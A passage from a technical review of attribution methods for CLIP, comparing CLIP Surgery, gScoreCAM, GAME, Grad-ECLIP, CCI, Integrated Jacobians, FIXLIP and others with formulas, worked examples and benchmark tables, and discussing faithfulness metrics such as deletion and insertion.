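The original attention's output isn't reversed, but the reversal returns when the layer adds this output to its input, as every transformer layer does. The sum can be more reversed than either part because their proportions vary from patch to patch. Replacing the feed-forward network's output with its average over all patches made almost no difference, so that network isn't the main cause either.

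These results weaken the claim that attention links the wrong regions, at least in the last layer. Attention still matters, since changing it was enough to reverse the sign in Li and colleagues' test. The new attention may give the object's patches a signal strong enough to remain after the addition.

The last row of the table concerns a different quantity. The class token collects a weighted value from every patch, and Liu and colleagues compared each of these contributions with the text. For patch $i$, with $x_i$ as its normalized token, $a_i^h$ as the attention it gets from the class token in attention head $h$, and $W^h$ and $P$ as fixed matrices of the model, the contribution is

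$$C_i=P\sum_h a_i^h\,W^h x_i.$$

With the class token's attention included, the best patch was inside the box in 65.7% of cases, compared with 21.8% for the values alone. CLIP therefore has information about the object's position, which the class token collects, but the final patch tokens are a poor source of it.

Lee and Choi attribute the reversal to CLIP's training, which compares only the final class token with the text and so affects a patch only as far as the class token attends to it. They argue that patches on the object receive a weak training signal and keep local detail instead of becoming similar to the text. This explains why patches need not match the prompt, but not why object patches match it less than background patches do. The argument also fits poorly with the 65.7%, which suggests that the class token draws much of its text-related content from the object.

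They add that the text embedding carries little meaning. In the last layer of the text encoder, the token that becomes the embedding gives 68% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text and only 14% to the words that describe the object. But the same embedding is good enough to match whole pictures with captions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Spots that appear for every prompt

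Similarity maps also have bright spots in places unrelated to the prompt. Li and colleagues computed maps for an empty text and found much the same spots, so the prompt's content can't be causing them. They attribute the spots to features that all prompts share. CLIP has to distinguish a huge number of things, but each uses only a few features, and the many others add the same pattern to every map.

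CLIP Surgery removes this pattern by subtracting what the prompts have in common. Li and colleagues write the step channel by channel, but adding up the channels gives a simple formula. If $c_{i,t}$ is the cosine between patch $i$ and prompt $t$, and $s_u$ is the probability of prompt $u$ after a softmax over the CLIP scores, the corrected map is

$$S_{i,t}=c_{i,t}-\sum_u s_u\,c_{i,u}.$$

CLIP Surgery's subtraction has the same form as Grad-CAM computed on softmax probabilities. The main difference is that CLIP multiplies its scores by up to 100 before the softmax, while CLIP Surgery multiplies them by only 2. At that scale, two prompts whose scores differ by 0.1 get weights that differ by 22%, so CLIP Surgery subtracts something close to a plain average over the list of prompts.

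With only one prompt, the formula would give zero everywhere, so Li and colleagues subtract the map of an empty text instead.

The subtraction improves the maps less than the new attention does. On PASCAL Context, changing the attention and adding the second path raised mSC from −16.73% to 31.15%, and the subtraction raised it to 34.32%. The average IoU rose from 15.76% to 43.47%, then to 46.28%.

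### gScoreCAM against CLIP Surgery

Li and colleagues also ran gScoreCAM on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They resized every picture to 224 × 224 pixels and gave all methods the same text embeddings, averaged over 85 phrasings of each class name. The table shows the average IoU in percent on ImageNet-S50, a set of ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, and on COCO. GAME doesn't run on ResNets.

| Method | ImageNet-S50, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-S50, ViT-B/16 | COCO, ResNet-50 | COCO, ViT-B/16 |
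|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity map | 28.18 | 27.87 | 10.53 | 9.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.39 | 28.59 | 13.11 | 9.89 |
| GAME | Not applicable | 43.37 | Not applicable | 18.33 |
| RCLIP | 54.45 | 48.00 | 21.87 | 26.12 |
| gScoreCAM | 62.21 | 24.75 | 12.98 | 13.59 |
| CLIP Surgery | 66.05 | 62.41 | 29.24 | 35.23 |

On ImageNet-S50, gScoreCAM comes close to CLIP Surgery with the ResNet but does worst of all with the transformer. Its score fell just as sharply on PASCAL VOC, from 48.53% with the ResNet to 11.33% with the transformer. A coarser grid can't be the reason, because at this image size ViT-B/16 has 14 × 14 cells and ResNet-50 has only 7 × 7.

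gScoreCAM's maps weren't reversed on the transformer, though. Their mSC on ImageNet-S50 was 7.5%, compared with 33.8% on ResNet-50, so they were still slightly brighter on the object. Grad-CAM's contrast fell from 1.3% to −11.1%. Masking the picture and rescoring it seems to protect gScoreCAM from the reversal, but what remains is a faint contrast that makes for poor outlines.

On COCO, by contrast, gScoreCAM's IoU was about 13% on both models, and with ResNet-50 it was no better than Grad-CAM. But in Chen and colleagues' tests on RN50x16, gScoreCAM found almost twice as many COCO objects as Grad-CAM. The two tests used different models, prompts and measures (average IoU gives partial credit, unlike box accuracy), and each came from a group promoting its own method. In both sets of results, gScoreCAM works on ResNets when a picture has one main object, but the results differ on its advantage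 in crowded scenes.

They also differ on GAME. Chen and colleagues found it on par with gScoreCAM on COCO with ViT-B/32, but here GAME leads by 4.7 points on COCO and 18.6 on ImageNet-S50.

Score weighting can also mark the background on transformers trained without CLIP's method. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), Score-CAM maps for an ordinary ViT-B/16 classifier spread over sky, water and foliage. But wide maps can still mark regions that matter to the network. *VisionLogic* (2025) used Score-CAM and Grad-CAM to find the region behind a feature inside a ViT-B/16, then removed that region to test whether the feature switched off. It did in 92.0% of cases with Score-CAM and 87.7% with Grad-CAM. However, Score-CAM's regions covered more of the picture (33.1% against 23.0%), which makes the test easier to pass.

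### What a repaired map explains

CLIP Surgery's maps fit objects well, but what they explain is less clear. *Grad-ECLIP* argues that changing the model's architecture makes an explanation harder to interpret, and that a similarity map can highlight features the model doesn't use in its prediction.

Li and colleagues present their method as an explanation of the original CLIP, since it uses the original weights and needs no training. It also leaves the original path intact, so the CLIP score doesn't change. But the map comes from the second path, which doesn't feed into the score. A bright patch on a dog shows that CLIP's weights can recognise the dog there, which is useful for outlining it, but doesn't show whether the dog raised the score. Testing that requires changing the picture and scoring it again.

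The contributions that Liu and colleagues measured don't have this weakness, because the class token actually receives them. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) applies a similar approach to RN50x16, the model gScoreCAM was designed around. RN50x16's attention pooling adds up contributions from every cell, channel and attention head, so one can compare each contribution with the text without altering the model.

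They used these contributions to outline everything in PASCAL Context scenes and reached an average IoU of 26.2%. MaskCLIP, which skips the last layer's attention and compares each cell's value with the text, reached 22.8%. Attention based on similarity between cells, a repair like CLIP Surgery's, reached 22.2%. This version compared queries with queries and keys with keys, while CLIP Surgery compares values with values, so it isn't a direct test of CLIP Surgery. Still, the result suggests that such repairs help less on large ResNets than on transformers.

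### More than a hundred Grad-CAM maps for one picture

Poor results on transformers can also come from how a researcher sets the method up. A convolutional network has an obvious target layer with obvious channels, and a transformer doesn't. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, an audit from August 2026, list the decisions that someone has to make:

- **The layer.** Middle layers often give more plausible maps than the last one, where maps based on patch gradients can be almost blank.
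- **The numbers to use as channels.** Each layer offers six candidates, including the tokens before attention, the attention percentages and the layer's final output. A map made from attention percentages shows which patches a token draws on, and a map made from tokens shows which patches contain features that affect the score.
- **The gradients.** The weights can come from the class token's gradient or from the average over the patch tokens.

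These choices give well over 100 different maps for a single picture and class on one ViT-B/16. In Wall and colleagues' example of a terrier photograph, some maps mark the dog, some mark its surroundings, and some look almost inverted.

CLIP's structure may be one cause of inverted maps. At the last layer, the class token's gradient points roughly in the direction that increases similarity with the prompt. Weighting the patch tokens by this gradient therefore gives approximately the similarity map, which is inverted in CLIP. Ye and colleagues used this layer and gradient when they tested gScoreCAM on small objects, so their version would usually select different channels from Chen and colleagues' version.

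Most papers don't give readers enough information to tell such versions apart. Wall and colleagues searched the proceedings of major computer vision and machine learning conferences and the journal *IEEE Access*, and found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a relative such as Score-CAM to transformers. They sorted the papers by how they support this use:

| Support for using the method on a transformer | Papers |
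|---|---|
| Cites only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justifies the adaptation or names an earlier one as its basis | 26 |
| Cites an adaptation without saying whether it was used | 18 |
| Cites only a software library | 17 |
| Cites nothing | 13 |

The 26 papers in the second row contain 13 distinct adaptations, nine of which were not adopted by any of the other papers. The search covered only some venues, so the exact shares may not hold for the whole field.

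In 135 of the 175 papers, the heatmaps were only illustrations. Another 23 used them as part of a working system, for instance to choose which patches to hide, and 17 used them for measurements. A vague description of how the heatmaps were made does more harm in the latter 40 papers, because an unreported choice of layer can change the results as well as the pictures.

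## How do later methods trace a CLIP score to image regions?

gScoreCAM picks channels by their gradients, masks the picture with each one and weights the channel by the masked picture's CLIP score. Competing methods change at least one of these steps. Some take their weights directly from attention or gradients and need no masked copies. Others still hide parts of the picture and rescore it, but choose the parts differently. Several newer methods also split the score by word, so that a region gets a separate value for each word in the prompt.

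### GAME, MaskCLIP and M2IB

GAME is slightly older than gScoreCAM. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) introduced it for transformers in general, including those that mix image and text tokens. CLIP processes image and text tokens separately, so its image encoder needs only the simplest version of the method.

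GAME takes each head's matrix $A$ of attention percentages, multiplies every entry by the gradient of the score with respect to it, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. It then adds up the layers from first to last:

$$\bar A=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{heads}}\left(\nabla A\odot A\right)^+,\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R.$$

The matrix $R$ starts as the identity, because each token initially depends only on itself. Multiplying by $R$ accounts for how earlier layers mixed the tokens. After the last layer, the class token's row of $R$ is the heatmap.

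Suppose that in one head the class token gives 60% of its attention to a dog patch and 30% to a grass patch, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.2. Multiplying attention by gradient gives 0.30 for the dog patch and −0.06 for the grass patch, and the negative value is set to zero. This method takes one forward and one backward pass, compared with gScoreCAM's 301 forward passes, but does not measure how the score changes when a region is removed.

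MaskCLIP needs no gradients either. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, developed it to outline objects, not to explain scores. With a single attention head, for simplicity, ResNet CLIP's attention pooling gives the image embedding before normalization as the weighted sum

$$I=\sum_i a_i\,F(v_i),$$

where $v_i$ is the value of cell $i$, $a_i$ its attention weight and $F$ a linear projection. MaskCLIP discards the attention weights and compares each $F(v_i)$ with the text embedding. On ViT CLIP it does the same in the last attention layer. According to *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026), researchers now widely use this value-only version of CLIP as a reference in evaluations.

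Because MaskCLIP discards the attention weights, its map poorly reflects how much each cell contributes to the score. If a cell on a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with the prompt and receives 60% of the attention, it adds 0.18 to the weighted sum. If a cell on a distant sign has a similarity of 0.35 and receives 1% of the attention, it adds 0.0035. MaskCLIP would make the sign cell brighter, although the dog cell contributes about fifty times as much.

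M2IB, the multi-modal information bottleneck, is closer to gScoreCAM because it also looks for parts of the picture that preserve the score. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, replace features inside the network with random noise, where gScoreCAM blanks out pixels. If $f$ is the output of the chosen layer and $\varepsilon$ is noise, the next layer receives

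$$Z=\lambda\odot f+\sigma(1-\lambda)\odot\varepsilon.$$

Each feature has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the feature intact, and 0 turns it into pure noise. M2IB adjusts these values separately for each picture and prompt to keep the cosine similarity with the text high while letting through as little information about the picture as possible. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly M2IB penalizes information. Regions that still carry information at the end are bright in the heatmap.

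gScoreCAM can only test masks that match one of CLIP's channels, whereas M2IB can find any combination of features. The price is a less stable result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, point out that the random noise leads to different maps on different runs, and that changing $\beta$ can change the explanation entirely. M2IB also measures importance by the amount of information, which is never negative, so it can't mark evidence against a prompt. In their example, the M2IB map for a dog also highlights a cat's face. Their replacement scales all features by one shared number and lets the noise shrink to zero, which removes the randomness, and it can identify features that lower the score.

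### Grad-ECLIP

Grad-ECLIP applies the idea behind the original class activation map to CLIP's attention. The original map came from reordering two sums in a classifier, and *Grad-ECLIP* finds a similar pair of sums in the last attention layer of ViT CLIP. There, the class token collects a weighted sum of values:

$$o=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\operatorname{softmax}_i\left(\frac{q_{\text{cls}}\,k_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{C}}\right),$$

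where $q_{\text{cls}}$ is the class token's query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value at location $i$, and $C$ is the number of channels. The rest of the network turns $o$ into the image embedding and then into the score $S$.

That remaining part isn't linear, so the derivation approximates the score by a weighted sum of the channels of $o$. It chooses the weights so that the approximation has the same slope as the real score, which makes each weight a gradient:

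$$S\approx\sum_c w_c\,o_c,\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}.$$

Inserting the formula for $o$ and swapping the sums gives one value for each patch:

$$S\approx\sum_i\left(\sum_c w_c\,a_i\,v_{ic}\right).$$

The heatmap is the bracketed term with negative values set to zero. Grad-CAM has a separate gradient for each cell and averages them to get one weight per channel. Here all patches feed into the single vector $o$, so each channel has only one gradient and no averaging is needed.

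The approximation covers only part of the score, because the last layer's map leaves out information that the class token carries from earlier layers. One can compute the same kind of map for every layer and add the maps up, but *Grad-ECLIP* uses only the last layer for images. It uses the last eight for text, where the same derivation gives an importance value for each word.

### Why Grad-ECLIP replaces the softmax attention

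The softmax weights $a_i$ are extremely sparse in CLIP, so the maps showed only a few patches. *Grad-ECLIP* therefore replaces these weights with the raw similarities between the query and keys, rescaled so the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

Take three patches whose matches, after division by $\sqrt{C}$, are 8, 5 and 2:

| Patch | Match | Softmax weight | Rescaled weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 8 | 0.950 | 1 |
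| Dog's back | 5 | 0.047 | 0.5 |
| Grass | 2 | 0.002 | 0 |

With the softmax, the dog's back would be almost invisible next to its face. After rescaling, the back counts half as much as the face, so the map covers more of the dog.

But CLIP takes only 4.7% of its weighted sum from the dog's back. The rescaled weights make the map show more of the dog, but they also make it a less exact breakdown of the score, because the patch values no longer add up to the approximation they came from. *Grad-ECLIP* justifies the change by arguing that the softmax can miss important information in other locations. In its faithfulness tests, the rescaled weights also do better than no location weights.

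The rescaling is also the main difference between Grad-ECLIP and GAME's last layer. In a single attention head, the gradient of the score with respect to $a_i$ is $\sum_c w_c v_{ic}$, because $a_i$ multiplies $v_i$ in the sum. GAME multiplies this gradient by $a_i$, which gives the bracket above. GAME then adds the earlier layers and removes negative values in each head separately, whereas Grad-ECLIP removes them after summing all the channels.

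Grad-ECLIP uses gradients directly as weights, while gScoreCAM uses them to choose which channels to rescore. Grad-ECLIP's approach suits transformers better because a negative value with a negative gradient correctly counts in favour of the prompt, whereas gScoreCAM would probably discard such a channel.

The method extends to ResNet CLIP because attention pooling is itself an attention layer. Its query comes from the average of all cells instead of a class token, but the steps are the same. *Grad-ECLIP* shows maps for ResNet-50 that are less noisy than Grad-CAM's, though this comparison relies on selected examples. The derivation doesn't apply to models such as ALBEF because they pass image and text through further shared attention layers, so the output of the last image layer is no longer close to the final embedding.

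### Removing a region instead of keeping it

Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), which Agarwal and colleagues introduced, returns to masking and rescoring. It differs from gScoreCAM in what it masks and in which part it leaves visible:

1. Run CLIP on the picture and record the score $s$ and the patch embeddings.
2. Sort the patches into $K=7$ clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors. One cluster might cover a dog and another the grass.
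3. For each cluster, set the attention to its patches to zero and compute the new score $s_k$.
4. Divide each drop in the score by the sum of all the drops:
$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j(s-s_j)}.$$
5. Give every patch the weight of its cluster.

Blocking attention avoids the black areas that masked pixels create, although CLIP wasn't trained on pictures with missing patches either. The clusters also don't overlap, so a region can't become brighter just because many channels cover it, as it can in Score-CAM. Since the weights are ratios, the choice between cosines and logits has no effect, although it matters a lot for gScoreCAM.

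The clusters don't depend on the prompt, so eight image embeddings are enough to explain any number of prompts for one picture. The number of clusters seems to matter little, as results were stable with three to ten.

The published formula allows the ratio to have the wrong sign when hiding a cluster raises the score. For example, if hiding one cluster lowers the score by 0.03 and hiding another raises it by 0.04, the drops add up to −0.01. Dividing each drop by this sum gives weights of −3 and 4, so the region that supports the prompt gets the negative weight.

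Agarwal and colleagues also describe the blocking in two ways. In the paper, they apply it in every layer, but in the supplement they apply it only in the last one, which saves running the whole network again for each cluster. These are different tests, because by the last layer the grass patches and the class token may already have absorbed information about the dog. Blocking the dog's patches only in that layer leaves the information in place, while blocking them in every layer keeps it out from the start.

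### When two regions can replace each other

gScoreCAM and Score-CAM keep a region, while CCI removes it. These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a region matters if two regions supply the same evidence.

Suppose the prompt is "a man playing tennis" and the picture shows a man, a racket and a court. An empty picture scores 0.10. The man adds 0.06. Either the racket or the court adds 0.10, but both together add no more than one alone. The full picture therefore scores 0.26.

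| Region | Score with only this region | Score-CAM weight at scale 100 | Score without this region | CCI weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.16 | 0.009 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Racket | 0.20 | 0.495 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Court | 0.20 | 0.495 | 0.26 | 0 |

Score-CAM barely highlights the man and CCI highlights only him, yet both maps follow correctly from the same CLIP scores. The racket alone produces most of the score, but the score stays high without it as long as the court is visible.

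The CCI map doesn't show everything CLIP uses, because it leaves out the tennis equipment. The Score-CAM map highlights the racket, but CLIP doesn't need it, and the score doesn't collapse when it is hidden. Finding this redundancy requires hiding the racket and the court together, which lowers the score to 0.16.

Clustering helps with one kind of redundancy. Two similar dogs often end up in the same cluster, so CCI hides both and the score falls, but the result doesn't show which dog mattered more.

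### Why one map per prompt may not be enough

All the maps described so far give each region one value for the whole prompt. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) object that this doesn't fit how CLIP works. The score is a sum of products, each with one factor from the image and one from the text, so an image feature affects the score only in combination with a text feature.

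For the prompt "a dog with a frisbee", the contributions might look like this:

| Region | With "dog" | With "frisbee" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Frisbee | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

A single map shows only the last column. It marks both objects about equally, but doesn't show which word each object supports or that each counts against the other's word. If CLIP had confused the two objects, the values within each row would be swapped, but the map would be the same.

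The objection is that the totals, though correct, leave out information. For a one-word prompt such as "dog", there is also little to split. With longer prompts, one could run gScoreCAM on "dog" and "frisbee" separately, but those maps would explain the score for each word, not the score for the full prompt. CLIP's text encoder combines the words of a prompt into one embedding, and the full prompt's score isn't the sum of the scores for its words.

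Moeller and colleagues found that the hidden column entries often have opposite signs. They took COCO images with a caption that mentions two different objects and measured the contribution of each object's region when paired with each object's name. The contribution was positive in 97.1% of cases when the region was paired with its own object's name, and negative in 65.6% when it was paired with the other's.

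### Integrated Jacobians

Moeller and colleagues obtained these values with a method called Integrated Jacobians. It compares the picture $a$ and the text $b$ with two references that should carry no information, a black picture $r_a$ and a text $r_b$ made of padding tokens. The method divides up the quantity

$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b),$$

where $f$ is the CLIP score. The subtractions remove whatever the picture scores without a meaningful text and whatever the text scores without a meaningful picture. What remains depends on having both.

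To divide it up, the method moves gradually from each reference to the real input and averages the encoder's gradients along the way. It uses 50 steps by default. For an encoder, which has many outputs, the gradients form a table called a Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of output and input. If $J^a$ and $J^b$ are the averaged Jacobians of the two encoders, image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ together contribute

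$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\left(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\right)(b-r_b)_j.$$

The two encoders can be treated separately because neither uses the other's input. Summing over the features within each patch and each word gives one value for every patch-word pair. The values for "dog" form a heatmap for that word, and the values for an image region show which words it supports.

Grad-CAM and gScoreCAM compute gradients only at the full input image, where these may be small because the score has already levelled off. Averaging gradients along a path leading to that image also captures features that raised the score earlier in the path. This takes more passes through the model than Grad-CAM but requires no masks.

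Apart from small numerical errors, the values add up to the four-term quantity above. They add up to the CLIP score itself only if every score with a reference is close to zero, which may not be true of CLIP's cosines. If the full score were 0.30 and the three reference scores were 0.18, 0.15 and 0.16, the values would add up to 0.13. According to *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026), earlier work found that ignoring the references makes little practical difference, but that work studied pairs of texts.

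To save computation, Moeller and colleagues apply the method to the second-to-last layer instead of the pixels. By that layer, the patch showing a dog has already exchanged information with the rest of the picture. Grad-ECLIP and gScoreCAM on transformers have the same limitation.

The word-specific maps still locate objects well. On COCO with OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the brightest patch for an object's name fell inside the object's bounding box in 79.0% of cases. Interaction-CAM, a simpler extension of Grad-CAM to pairs, reached 54.6%, and multiplying the final patch and word embeddings directly reached 21.4%.

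### FIXLIP

FIXLIP measures interactions by masking instead of gradients. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, hide random sets of patches and words and record the CLIP score each time. They then fit a formula that predicts the score from what is visible:

$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}.$$

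$M$ is the set of visible patches and words, $e_i$ is the effect of patch or word $i$ alone, and $e_{ij}$ is the extra effect of $i$ and $j$ together. A pair can be a patch and a word, two patches, or two words. Integrated Jacobians leave out the last two kinds.

The tennis example fits this formula exactly. With the prompt fixed, the constant is 0.10, the man has an effect of 0.06, and the racket and the court each have an effect of 0.10. The pair of racket and court has an effect of −0.10, which keeps the same evidence from being counted twice. Neither the Score-CAM map nor the CCI map contains this pair effect.

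Each patch or word stays visible with probability $p$, which determines how much of the input is usually hidden. The resulting coefficients are weighted Banzhaf interactions, named after an index from game theory that measures how much a voter's support changes the outcome of a vote. Baniecki and colleagues also give a formula for converting them back into an ordinary heatmap:

$$\text{value}_i=e_i+p\sum_{j\neq i}e_{ij}.$$

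For the racket this is $0.10-0.10p$, and for the man it is always 0.06. If $p$ is near 0, the racket is usually tested alone and gets close to 0.10, which matches Score-CAM's ranking. If $p$ is near 1, almost everything else is visible and the racket gets close to zero, as in CCI. The racket's value is higher than the man's at $p=0.3$ and lower at $p=0.5$. Keeping and removing a region therefore correspond to the two extremes of $p$, and no single heatmap can be right for every value of $p$.

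FIXLIP needs far more scores than gScoreCAM. A ViT-B/16 with 196 patches and a text of 30 tokens has 25,425 possible pairs, and Baniecki and colleagues used about two million scores for each picture and caption. They can compute this many because CLIP encodes pictures and texts separately. Encoding $m$ masked pictures and $m$ masked texts once, then comparing each picture with each text, gives $m^2$ scores, so about 1,450 of each would be enough. For larger inputs they estimate only some of the pairs, such as those among the 72 patches and words with the largest individual effects.

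FIXLIP's formula has no terms for interactions among three or more inputs. If CLIP's score changes only when a man, a racket and a ball are all present, FIXLIP has to spread that effect over the terms for single inputs and pairs.

### Maps for single words

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) shows that existing one-map methods can also produce separate maps for words. It runs a method such as GAME repeatedly with different words hidden and records how each patch's value changes.

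Suppose a patch on the dog has a value of 0.9 for "dog frisbee", 0.8 if only "dog" is visible, 0.2 if only "frisbee" is visible and 0.1 if both words are hidden. Adding "dog" raises the value by 0.7 whether or not "frisbee" is visible, so "dog" gets 0.7. Adding "frisbee" raises it by 0.1, so "frisbee" gets 0.1. When a word's effect depends on which other words are visible, the method uses the word's Shapley value, which is its average effect over all possible orders of adding the words.

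To test this, they used grids of four pictures with prompts that name up to four of the objects. The score is the share of the explanation that links words to the right pictures, and random explanations get 0.25. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

| Method | One object named | Two objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskCLIP | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| GAME | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
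| FIXLIP | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Grad-ECLIP, split by word | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| MaskCLIP, split by word | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GAME, split by word | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The one-map methods can score low even when they mark the right places. Each picture in the grid matches only one of the words, so a map that is the same for every word can score at most 0.50 with two objects and 0.25 with four. GAME's 0.46 is close to the two-object limit. When GAME and MaskCLIP make a separate map for each word, they beat even the methods designed for pairs, so the weakness comes from using one map for a whole prompt, not from attention or similarity themselves.

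The same procedure should work for gScoreCAM, which also produces a map for any masked text, but it would be slow. Four words have 16 combinations of visible and hidden words, so at Chen and colleagues' 7.4 seconds per map, one picture would take about two minutes.

A faster approach is to compare words and patches directly. In *What does CLIP see per token?*, Khan and Lee (2026) take the text encoder's final token for each word, project it into the shared embedding space and compute its cosine similarity with every patch. Their method, TCLIP, averages the maps from 25 slightly shifted copies of the image to compensate for the coarse patch grid. On ViT-B/32, TCLIP got 19.1% of COCO boxes right, compared with 12.7% for gScoreCAM. But gScoreCAM reaches 20.8% on RN50x16, a result Khan and Lee don't include in their comparison.

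TCLIP's maps have a weaker link to the CLIP score than its accuracy suggests. Like the final patch tokens, the word tokens don't enter the score directly, because the end token is the only text token CLIP uses to compute it. In CLIP's text encoder, a word's token also contains no information about later words, so for a given image, TCLIP must produce the same map for "green" in "green car" as in "green apple".

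Shankar and colleagues used this left-to-right order to predict where people look while they listen to a sentence. They made a map for each word with Integrated Jacobians and added up the maps from the start of the sentence to the current word. In one scene, the map for "the boy will eat" moves to a cake before the sentence mentions it, as people's eyes do. Across 18 scenes, all four CLIP models they tested favoured the right object more after a verb that fitted only that object, such as "eat", than after one that fitted several, such as "move".

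They set negative contributions to zero because they considered them unreliable, and this gave the best predictions of human gaze. Moeller and colleagues instead interpret negative contributions as evidence that CLIP penalizes mismatches. The better gaze predictions don't show which interpretation is right, because people may not look at objects that don't match a word, regardless of how those objects affect the CLIP score.

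*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç et al., 2026) addresses a related problem, in which the map for one object spreads to other objects with a similar meaning. Before computing the map, the method removes the part of the text embedding that is shared with the similar concepts. Like subtracting the maps of competing prompts, this makes the map more specific to the named object, but the map then explains the match with an altered embedding instead of the original CLIP score.

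## Does a map on the right object show what drove the score?

A map on the right object does not necessarily show what drove the score, because a model can recognise an object by something else in the picture. Agarwal and colleagues show a photograph of a water ouzel, a small bird that lives beside streams. CLIP labels it correctly, and their CCI map attributes the label to the water around the bird. If that is right, a correct explanation of the score has to mark the water. A localization test would count such a map as a failure and give a higher score to one that outlined the bird.

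*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. If every X-ray with a tumour in the training set also has a small cross at the bottom, a network can learn to rely on the cross. A user would probably reject a heatmap that marks the cross, even though it reveals the fault.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) points out that tests based on boxes assume the model uses only what is inside the box. Faithfulness tests don't need this assumption. Most alter the picture and check whether the model's output changes as it should if the map is right.

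### Hiding and restoring parts of the picture

Average Drop keeps only what the heatmap marks. It multiplies the picture by the map, runs the model again and measures how much of the original score disappears:

$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i},$$

where $Y_i$ is the class score for the whole picture $i$, $O_i$ is the score for the masked picture and $N$ is the number of pictures. Lower is better. A companion measure, Average Increase, is the percentage of pictures for which the score rises after masking.

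The deletion and insertion metrics, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed with RISE, use the map only to rank pixels. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and tracks the score. If the ranking is right, the score falls quickly and the area under the score curve is small. Insertion starts with an empty picture and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

Suppose a photograph of a water ouzel has four parts of equal size: the bird's head, its body, the water and the sky. A model gives "water ouzel" a probability of 0.05 when all four parts are hidden. The water adds 0.45, the head 0.20, the body 0.10 and the sky nothing, so the probability for the whole picture is 0.80. One map ranks the water first, then the head, then the body. Another map outlines the bird, so it ranks the head and the body ahead of the water.

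| Parts removed or restored | Deletion, water first | Deletion, bird first | Insertion, water first | Insertion, bird first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Three | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Four | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The map that starts with the water does better on both tests, although its brightest point misses the bird. It also has a lower Average Drop. The probability falls from 0.80 to 0.50 (37.5%) when only the water stays visible, and to 0.35 (56%) when only the bird does.

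Deletion and insertion have to agree here because each part has a fixed effect on the score. They can disagree when two parts supply the same evidence, as the racket and the court do in the tennis example.

### Score-CAM's results on an image classifier

Wang and colleagues ran these tests on VGG16 in their Score-CAM paper, using 2,000 random ImageNet pictures. For Average Drop and Average Increase, they blanked out half the pixels in every picture so no method could gain by marking a larger area. For deletion and insertion, they changed 1% of the pixels at a time.

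| Method | Average Drop (%) | Average Increase (%) | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 47.0 | 14.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Grad-CAM | 47.8 | 19.6 | 0.089 | 0.357 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5 | 18.9 | 0.082 | 0.346 |
| Score-CAM | 31.5 | 30.6 | 0.077 | 0.386 |

Score-CAM was best on all four measures, but its lead is large only on the first two.

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and six networks, without fixing the number of visible pixels. Score-CAM had the lowest Average Drop of the real methods on every network. It had the best insertion result on five of the six and the best deletion result on four. On VGG16, its deletion score of 9.52% was slightly worse than Grad-CAM++'s 8.82%.

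These results are history in two senses. They predate the methods designed for CLIP, and they concern classifiers with a fixed list of classes.

### Results on CLIP

The main comparison for CLIP comes from *Grad-ECLIP* and from Agarwal and colleagues, both using ViT-B/16 and the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures. *Grad-ECLIP* removes or restores 0.5% of the pixels at a time for 100 steps, which covers half of each picture. At each step it records CLIP's top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct class name scores highest among 1,000 names. The deletion and insertion results average this accuracy over the steps.

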